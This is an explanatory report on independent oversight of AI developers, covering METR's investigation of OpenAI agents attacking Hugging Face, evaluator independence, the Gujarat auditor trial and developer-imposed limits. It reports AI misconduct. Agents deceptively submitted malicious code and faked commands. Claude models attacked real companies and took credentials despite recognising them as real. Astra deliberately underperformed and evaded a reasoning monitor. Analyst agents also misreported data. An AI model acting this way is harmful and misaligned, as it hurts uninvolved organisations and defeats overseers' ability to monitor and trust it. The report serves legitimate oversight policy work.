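The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. Even these seven questions required far more reading than the researchers could do, so they gave most of it to AI. Analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with large trees of sub-agents beneath them, searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. They rated each finding from 1 to 5 and wrote summaries, and the researchers checked selected excerpts by hand. This used roughly $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI also raised the limit on the team's use of the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400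 million by the last visit. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the team did not have time to finish reading. It could not absorb much of the final results for three of the 12 searches, including the one for sophisticated evasion of security checks.

METR reported several problems with this analysis. One analyst agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an attacker had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. METR could not rule out that the analyst agents were deceptive, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but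 was not confident that it would have noticed them.

METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but it also thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". He thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better AI tools are making investigators more capable. This is one researcher's impression after one incident, but he gives reasons to expect investigations to get harder. The agents in this incident reasoned in readable language and were not generally much more capable than humans, which may not be true of future agents.

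The evidence also arrived in stages, as METR's timeline shows.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000; the full 1.2 million came late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Better grasp of the agents' reasoning; signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
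| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Discovery of faked commands in the transcripts and of how the agents had organised their joint projects |

Many entries were fragments of files, which is why 1.2 million of them made up only 70,000 or so messages and files.

On the second visit, the team took 15 messages about the attack, searched its transcripts for their authors, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity, and collected a fuller set. On the third visit, the team matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the new set, though it could not always find the exact action. Greenblatt wrote that the team reached a decent understanding of several central parts of the story only on the final day.

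If the investigation had ended after the two days planned, METR would have published a much weaker report, or none. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back twice and for giving them more data when they pointed out gaps. But the company decided whether to grant the extra days, and before each new invitation it had received a draft of what the researchers intended to say.

If each person read 200 messages a day, reading all 70,000 would take 350 person-days, or three and a half weeks for 20 people. Even that team could not come close to reading all the transcripts, so investigators of an incident on this scale will need AI tools however many people they have. Extra people would be most useful for checking those tools. For example, two researchers could judge the same excerpt separately, or compare a random sample of summaries with the original transcripts.

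### Six evaluators and 65 bank examiners

METR has a larger presence at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors who work inside large banks, as Amodei had in September.

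Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison with bank examiners counted against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, and Krell expected six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up.

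In a rough comparison with US bank supervision, METR's team is not thinly staffed by headcount. In June 2012 Thomas Curry, then the US Comptroller of the Currency, told the Senate Banking Committee that his office had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 per examiner. At that ratio, six evaluators would be enough for a company of 24,000 people, and Anthropic is much smaller than that.

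Headcount is a poor measure of how much there is to examine, though. At an AI developer, much of the activity comes from agents, and 1,200 of them produced more in five days than three researchers could read. Bank examiners also have a legal right to the bank's records, and they work from accounting rules and examination manuals that took decades to develop. The six people from METR have to spend part of their time working out many of their methods as they go. Krell is probably right that a team of this size can examine only a small part of the company, even if the ratio of examiners to employees doesn't show it.

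A large team can fail too. Curry gave his figure while explaining how his office had supervised JPMorgan before a series of derivatives trades cost the bank about $6 billion. The examiners were numerous, permanent and legally powerful, but they did not look closely at the part of the bank that made the trades. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of some of its reports to the Comptroller's office, and that examiners had not investigated repeated breaches of risk limits.

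METR could not easily repeat the arrangement across the industry. Six people at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would require 30 people, and METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. Those staff also run its research and its evaluations of new models.

### Why METR cannot simply hire more people

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that AI safety research was limited mainly by a shortage of talent, not money. METR then had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money for it. METR's *Updates* announced $71 million in commitments that August, enough to pay 35 people the top salary for about four years if there were no other costs.

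Money used to limit METR's recruitment more than it does now. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elizabethbarnes wrote that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so rapidly. METR now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot. Some researchers may also prefer building systems to inspecting them, or want daily access to a company's models instead of access only during an assessment.

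Other oversight bodies would have to recruit from the same small group. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, looked at proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would monitor developers continuously. A Massachusetts bill would let them test models in advance, question companies and make recommendations. She found that too few people have the right skills for a regime that strong, and that training them may take longer than many supporters realise. Legislation could create demand for these auditors faster than people can be trained, because learning to recognise a rigged grader in a training log probably takes years of work with such systems.

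Evaluation organizations recruit from developers and lose staff to them. An employee who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to judge it leniently now, even if the employer has promised independence. A long waiting period before such moves would reduce this incentive, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career when the field needs many more people.

A legal requirement for audits could weaken oversight in the short run. If every developer suddenly needs an auditor and few good ones exist, less competent firms will take the work. Developers could then choose a careless auditor and still comply with the law.

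### Free tokens, market fees and consulting contracts

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It does not accept money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an earlier post, elizabethbarnes said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, with conditions such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its funding.

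METR accepts free access to models and free tokens. Its *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them, and says METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Some companies give it access for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described the credits as something METR gets in exchange for helping to test models, which makes them sound more like payment.

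METR's distinction is reasonable, since METR cannot pay salaries or rent with tokens. The tokens for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, less than one percent of the $71 million METR had raised, so it could have bought them itself. But donors' money cannot buy METR access to an unreleased model or a desk at OpenAI. Because METR refuses developers' money, it has no fee to lose, but a developer could still withdraw the access that much of its work depends on.

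Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, and it generally asks the parties it works for to pay market value. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome of its work and, outside its evaluation contracts, accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in an organisation cannot take part in evaluating it.

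Evaluators have good reasons to charge the developers they examine. Philanthropists can lose interest, and donations may never be enough for a field that has to examine every large developer continuously. Apollo's ban on outcome-based fees also deals with the crudest form of pressure. But an evaluator that wants to work for the same company next year has a reason to please it even when the fee is fixed, and that reason is stronger when more of the evaluator's income comes from that company.

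Faculty's position is more complicated because of its parent company, Accenture. Reuters reported that Anthropic is working with Faculty on an arrangement that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Accenture also sells AI consulting, and in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. A damaging report by Faculty could hurt that consulting business, which is worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation. But Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of any one client, and it can recruit and train people on a scale that METR cannot.

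The US Congress addressed a similar problem in accounting after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to public companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably prevent Faculty from assessing Anthropic while Accenture and Anthropic were partners. That would exclude one of the few large organisations able to do the work, so lawmakers might prefer to start by requiring disclosure of all business between an evaluator's corporate group and the developer.

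### When the developer chooses

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, which has led experts to question the evaluators' independence. The choice can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent teams would estimate the chance of a serious incident at a company at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent, an average of 5 percent. If the company can guess these estimates and hires the team with the lowest, it will get an honest report of 2 percent without asking for a favourable answer.

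Neither company has clearly done this so far. Both invited METR, although METR had rejected an important argument in Anthropic's risk report in May and had published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents in August. A developer gains more from the approval of a respected critic than from that of an unknown firm, so companies have some reason to choose a demanding evaluator. That reason weakens if the public cannot tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, or if a report from either satisfies the law.

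An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also restrain itself. METR acknowledged this in a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack. It explained that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. The researchers also knew that their conduct might make developers less willing to bring in outsiders next time. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during the drafting, editing and redaction of the report, although METR stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

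METR took no payment for this investigation, so its policy on money could not have prevented the problem. The motive was not selfish either. If OpenAI had regretted inviting the researchers, the public might have learned nothing about the next incident, so keeping access may justify a slightly softer report. But readers cannot tell how much softer the report was. Many small concessions, made for good reasons, could add up to a report quite different from the one the evaluator would have written about a company it did not expect to work with again.

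The admission is valuable because few organisations would have made it. It also suggests judging any proposed reform by whether an evaluator could publish a report that infuriates the developer and still expect to do the next assessment.

### The trial in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

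Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year. Auditors visited each plant, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator, which could order a plant to close for serious violations. The plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. An auditor could therefore expect to lose a customer by reporting a violation, and could keep the customer and save money by writing down a harmless number without measuring anything.

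The trial covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. For plants in the new system they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say in the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements.
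- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings. The auditors knew that these back-checks would take place.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system and found its audits unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the smoke), but the true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the reported values were just below the legal limit, where a plant would pass without looking unusually clean.

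Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform therefore worked at least partly by changing auditors' incentives, and not only by bringing in more honest people.

The plants also cut their average emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The change was modest overall, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator drew on the trial and adopted random assignment of auditors.

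The random selection of plants makes this strong evidence that the package worked, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved little without the back-checks, or the back-checks might have been enough even if plants had kept choosing their own auditors.

### What carries over to AI

As in Gujarat's old audit system, the company under examination picks its AI evaluators and can decline to use them again. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to expect that this affects evaluators' reports, though it doesn't show how much. Gujarat's auditors routinely made up their readings under the old system. There is no sign that METR or the other well-known evaluators have done anything similar, and several of their reports were unwelcome to the companies concerned. If these evaluators are biased, the bias is more likely to be in what they emphasize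 and which doubts they leave out.

Random assignment is much harder with so few evaluators. In Gujarat, one trained auditor could measure smoke about as well as another, but a random draw among AI evaluators might send interpretability researchers to assess biological weapons risk. Each draw would have to be limited to organisations qualified for the task, and for some tasks there may be only one or two. New evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. METR's team understood far more on its third visit to OpenAI than on its first, and most of that gain would have been lost if a different organisation had made each visit.

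Back-checks depend on a measurement that someone else can repeat. A technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Most of the important questions about AI have no agreed measurement. If two evaluators disagree about whether a company's argument about catastrophic risk is adequate, no instrument can establish whether one of them was careless or they simply judged it differently.

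Some parts of an AI evaluation can be repeated, however, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully for the 15 messages that METR had tried to trace on its second visit, and found six of them instead of three. The number doubled even though neither side had any reason to fake it. A second team could repeat other work, such as counting suspicious actions in a fixed set of logs or scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks, if the developer preserved the logs and the exact version of the model.

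Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant, which is probably why plants polluted less when audits became accurate. A truthful report on an AI developer may lead only to bad publicity. Better incentives for evaluators would still give the public more information, but the trial gives little reason to expect a company that faces no penalties to behave more safely.

### Pooled funds, levies and independent assignment

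A pooled fund pays evaluators with money from many sources, and no single contributor decides who gets it. Philanthropic pools already support METR. Developers could also create their own pool, so that evaluators could earn market salaries without billing the company they were examining. This would help an evaluator that now depends on one large client. But a developer could stop contributing if it disliked the results. If it still chose its own evaluator, it would also keep the power that METR worried about in its footnote.

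A levy is a compulsory charge on the industry, so companies cannot withdraw it in protest. A levy of, for example, 0.1 percent on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year. By comparison, METR secured $71 million in commitments in six months of fundraising. Money alone would not solve the staff shortage, at least at first, but a levy could pay for training programmes and guarantee long careers in evaluation better than year-to-year donations can.

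A levy can go wrong when the firms that pay it can choose their supervisor. American banks pay fees to their supervisors, and before the financial crisis some could switch to a different federal agency by changing the type of charter they held. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees from the institutions it oversaw. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the crisis. States that license AI verification organisations could recreate this problem if each organisation's income depends on how many developers choose it.

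A government institute or an industry body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to developers, instead of letting developers choose their own. A developer could still object for a specific reason, such as a security concern or an evaluator's work for a competitor, but would have to give that reason to the assigning body. Terms of two or three years would let evaluators learn a company's systems without becoming permanently attached to it.

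This would come closest to removing METR's dilemma, because an angry developer could not refuse to have the evaluator back. It would also let somebody else choose the evaluator. A government might favour evaluators that share its politics, and an industry body might answer to the developers that fund it. Evaluators should not run the scheme alone either, since they would be dividing the work among themselves. A board with members from several of these groups, working to published criteria, would be harder for any one group to control.

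There are so few evaluators that a complete system of random assignment is probably some years away. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a random part of the main evaluator's work, could start sooner. The developer could still choose its main evaluator, while an outside body would pick the second team, which would be paid from a pool or levy. The second team would not need to learn about the whole company. Repeating a tenth of the on-site work on the Hugging Face attack, for example, would have taken about two person-days.

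## Limits that developers impose on their own

Independent assignment and back-checks help only while developers keep giving evaluators access. Most of the limits described so far were terms that evaluators accepted, sometimes reluctantly, in exchange for access. A developer can also impose unilateral limits, which the oversight body did not agree to. It can stop a test halfway, discourage its staff from talking to evaluators, hand over a model only days before release, or rewrite the policy in which it promised a review.

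Take-it-or-leave-it terms are a borderline case. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tested its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of security practices. An evaluator that agreed had legally consented, but one that refused would presumably have lost access to the models. A limit can reasonably be counted as imposed by the developer if the evaluator could neither change the term nor reject it and keep working, even if both sides signed it.

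Evaluators can also refuse to assess a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A refusal like this leaves the developer without a favourable quotation, but it does not delay a release.

Limits that a developer imposes unilaterally are not always worse than negotiated ones. Emergency stops are nearly always unilateral, while METR and Redwood Research agreed in advance to the rule that kept them from disclosing OpenAI's redactions.

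### Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and the company stopped all cyber evaluations that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

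All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular ran the test environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.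 An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, four days after stopping the tests, so Irregular is very unlikely to have agreed to the halt beforehand. Anthropic was right not to wait, because delay would have risked more attacks on strangers.

The halt had a clear reason but at first no stated end. On 30 July Anthropic described the lessons it had drawn and the improvements it planned, but didn't say which improvements had to be in place before outside tests could restart. An evaluator could not have known how long a halt to plan for. Anthropic announced the resumption on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The halt therefore lasted at most 39 days, which fits the "several weeks" that Reuters reported.

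Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly, so for part of the summer it could test how well its unreleased models hacked while outside evaluators could not. It could resume sooner because the breaches had occurred in an outside environment, and it could move its own high-risk tests to better-isolated machines without waiting for anyone else. It also built a classifier that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action and alerts a person. But Anthropic could perhaps have let evaluators run their tests on these repaired systems and kept only the faulty environments closed. Without such an arrangement, a company that released a model during a halt would be the only one to have checked the model's hacking ability.

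In the meantime, Anthropic was discussing a different kind of outside access with METR. METR would independently review the incidents, with all the transcripts and some access to the models involved.

### The new conditions for testers

When outside cyber evaluations resumed, evaluators had to follow practices Anthropic had drawn up. By default, a test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Before starting, evaluators should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for ways around it. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond them.

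Most of these rules affect oversight only by adding work, though small evaluators will find the preparation harder to manage than large ones will. Some of the rules would probably have prevented the July breaches, and Anthropic also follows them internally.

A model tested offline may seem less dangerous than it is, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. Under Anthropic's practices, an evaluator that wants internet access for a test of an unreleased model has to work with the company to determine whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes out of scope. This precaution is sensible, but it gives the developer a say in how realistic the test is.

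The rule about prompts raises a similar problem. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 simulated runs (about 12 percent) in one version of a test, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) after the testers made the rules more explicit. The figures come from the company's blog and need confirmation, but if they are roughly right, careful wording removes most of the behaviour that some evaluators want to study. A model that obeys a precise boundary in a test might still ignore a vague one in ordinary use. Evaluators who study this need permission to write vague prompts, which should be safe enough in a well-sealed sandbox.

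OpenAI had similar incidents that summer, but its outside testers stopped the tests themselves. OpenAI (2026) described two of the incidents on 4 August. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access for a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. In Irregular's test, an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations. It had found related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment, so one evaluator's mistake had affected several developers.

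OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers, assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping a run. Three days later, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would give testing partners "recommended" security controls for higher-risk evaluations. OpenAI also decides who gets the model, and it planned to have only "select" AI safety organisations, along with government agencies, test Astra. An evaluator that hoped to be selected therefore had a strong reason to follow the recommendations, even though it was formally free to disagree.

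| Measure | Who decided | Stated reason | Stated end condition | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to outside cyber evaluations of Claude | Anthropic | Claude may have reached the internet during tests | None on 30 July | Announced on 31 August |
| Security practices for outside cyber testers | Anthropic | The July incidents, and the reduced safeguards on models under test | None; Anthropic plans to keep refining them | Tests resumed under them |
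| Pause in capture-the-flag tests of OpenAI's models | Irregular | A model had exploited a real website | None in OpenAI's account | Not announced by 4 August |
| Pause in some internal work on Astra | OpenAI | Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Work could restart once it met the stricter security controls | As each project complied |

OpenAI's pause in internal work on Astra had the clearest end condition, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms. The staff responsible for a project knew what they had to fix before continuing. Anthropic could have given its outside evaluators the same kind of information in July by publishing even a provisional list of the practices it would require.

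### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. METR had no say in the decision, although Korbak had been its main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

The three researchers gave different accounts of what the company told them. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. He said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he was not told what he had said or done wrong or given anything in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for several months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what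 its agents think.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on commitments by several companies to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers wrote that board members and executives had supported this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

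Wang wrote that the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox, which had nothing to do with evaluators, Financial Express reported. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said the inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

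OpenAI maintains that an investigation found all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It wrote that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

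Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI, which says it generally keeps employment matters private, has not identified the information involved or released the investigation's findings. The researchers have not published the messages they sent to outsiders, and doing so could expose them to a new accusation of leaking. If OpenAI gave Korbak its reasons only orally, he has no document to show. METR should know what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

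Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while the researchers wrote that the company was developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak could have acted in good faith under unwritten norms and still have broken a rule as OpenAI later interpreted it. A dated copy of the policy that applied in August would help show whether this happened, and OpenAI could probably publish it without discussing anyone's employment record.

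Whichever account is right, the dismissals affect how much METR can learn. Its investigators need someone inside OpenAI who knows where the logs are, and knowing that was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI had grounds to replace him if he mishandled secrets, but METR still needed someone with his knowledge. If he did not mishandle them, OpenAI punished him for the cooperation that outside investigations depend on.

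Other employees have read that two colleagues lost their jobs after being told that their contact with outside organisations was the problem, but they have not read which message went too far. Their safest response now is to tell evaluators less than they could, and evaluators would never find out what they had missed. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. There is no independent measure of this, and the researchers have an interest in the claim, but it is plausible. thezvi argued that OpenAI could repair the damage only with credible signals, since it would have declared its support for open dialogue in any case.

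Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four assessors it signed in November, with two assessments planned, ITPro reported. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The November agreements partly do this by including approved contacts. An employee on Apollo's list knows that talking to Apollo is allowed, which protects them better than an unwritten norm did.

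OpenAI had previously dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The public did not learn at the time what they had allegedly leaked. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, has since said he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. The similarity to the 2026 case explains why many people outside OpenAI believed the three researchers, but it is weak evidence about what any of them did.

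### Testing time before a release

A developer can also limit evaluators by giving them the model late. Because the developer sets the release date, it decides how long evaluators have for any test that might affect the release. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a reference wiki, cites Financial Times reporting that testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, compared with six months or more for GPT-4 in 2023. Even with the longer testing period for GPT-4, the evaluator ARC never had the version that OpenAI deployed.

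Apollo had roughly three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026, according to MindStudio, though this figure is uncertain. OpenAI had announced on 7 August, 27 days before the release, that selected safety organisations would test the model. OpenAI reported in the system card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of the UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra, and that the institute could not complete its tests of how well the model can be monitored when it acts as an agent.

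Those unfinished tests concerned one of the least reassuring of OpenAI's own results. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this behaviour reliably if a model attempted it. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the quicker ways to look for deception. If it works less well, evaluators need other experiments and can learn less about Astra in three days than they could about an older model.

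Apollo's published assessments also show how often OpenAI releases new models. They include six between 18 November 2025 and 9 July 2026, or one every 47 days on average. Even an evaluator that started on each model the day after the previous release would average less than seven weeks per model, and Apollo was also assessing models from Anthropic and Meta.

With so little time, evaluators tend to compare a new model with its predecessors. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison, and had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5 in April. Such comparisons are useful but can miss gradual change. If each of five successive models is 15 percent riskier than the one before it, no single increase looks substantial, but the fifth model is about twice as risky as the one that preceded all five.

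Developers have reasons for giving evaluators access late. The final version may be ready only shortly before the planned release, and every week of delay costs money and can help a competitor. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time, but the results may not hold for the finished model. In May 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Someone then had to check whether this was still true of the version customers would use.

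Evaluators can continue testing after a release, but by then the developer has already decided to release the model, and the public version has safeguards that can hide the model's capabilities. A developer could at least state in each system card how many days each outside evaluator had with the final version. This would reveal no trade secrets and would let readers see whether testing time was shrinking from one model to the next.

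### Rewriting the policy that promised review

A company can promise outside review in its safety policy, but it can change the policy without asking an evaluator. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten such promises.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review was not meant to cover whether Anthropic had judged the risks correctly. Version 3.0 introduced outside review of the reasoning in the company's risk reports. In certain circumstances, Anthropic must appoint experts to read a report with few or no redactions and publicly assess its reasoning.

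The new kind of review goes deeper than the old one, as METR's critical review of May 2026 showed. A reviewer of procedures could only have confirmed that Anthropic had written its risk assessment on time. But the earlier promise was firmer about timing, because a review fell due every year whatever Anthropic thought of its models. The new promise is conditional, which makes it weaker if Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply. So far Anthropic has invited reviewers regularly. The change would start to narrow oversight if Anthropic stopped inviting them and maintained that its policy did not require it to.

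OpenAI's change is easier to judge. It clearly narrowed the company's original promise by replacing a commitment to outside audits with an option to arrange outside tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities and what it must do as they emerge. The first version, published in December 2023, stated that qualified, independent third parties would audit the results of its evaluations, at intervals set by an internal safety group or at the request of OpenAI's leadership or board. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible.

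OpenAI has gone beyond this minimum in practice. It treats outside tests as a supplement to its own evaluations under the framework, and its system card for Astra includes results from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK institute. But under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could have released the model without either organization's tests if it had decided that no deeper testing was needed. The November agreements do not change this, because they are separate contracts for particular assessments.

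Companies need to be able to revise these policies. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 may be useless for agents that work unsupervised for days, and an annual check of procedures can become a formality. But if a developer deletes a promise of review, an auditor who later checks the company against its own policy would not count the missing review as a violation, unless the audit also covered what the company had removed and why.

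## How governments reduce audit duties and testing institutes

A developer would find it harder to escape an audit required by law than to delete a promise from its own safety policy, because only a legislature can repeal a legal duty. California's legislature passed a bill containing such a duty in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 legislators added an audit requirement to a second bill and removed it about seven weeks later. Government testing institutes are easier to change than legal duties, because their work depends mostly on ministers' decisions and on agreements with companies.

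Deleting a clause from a bill narrows oversight only in comparison with the earlier draft, since auditors who are already working lose nothing. The comparison is still useful because bills are public, so anyone can see which powers legislators dropped.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, and to some models built from them.

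In June 2024 a committee of the state Assembly added a strong audit requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a model commercially or releasing it. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The developer would presumably have picked the auditor, but the auditor could have delayed a release by refusing to certify.

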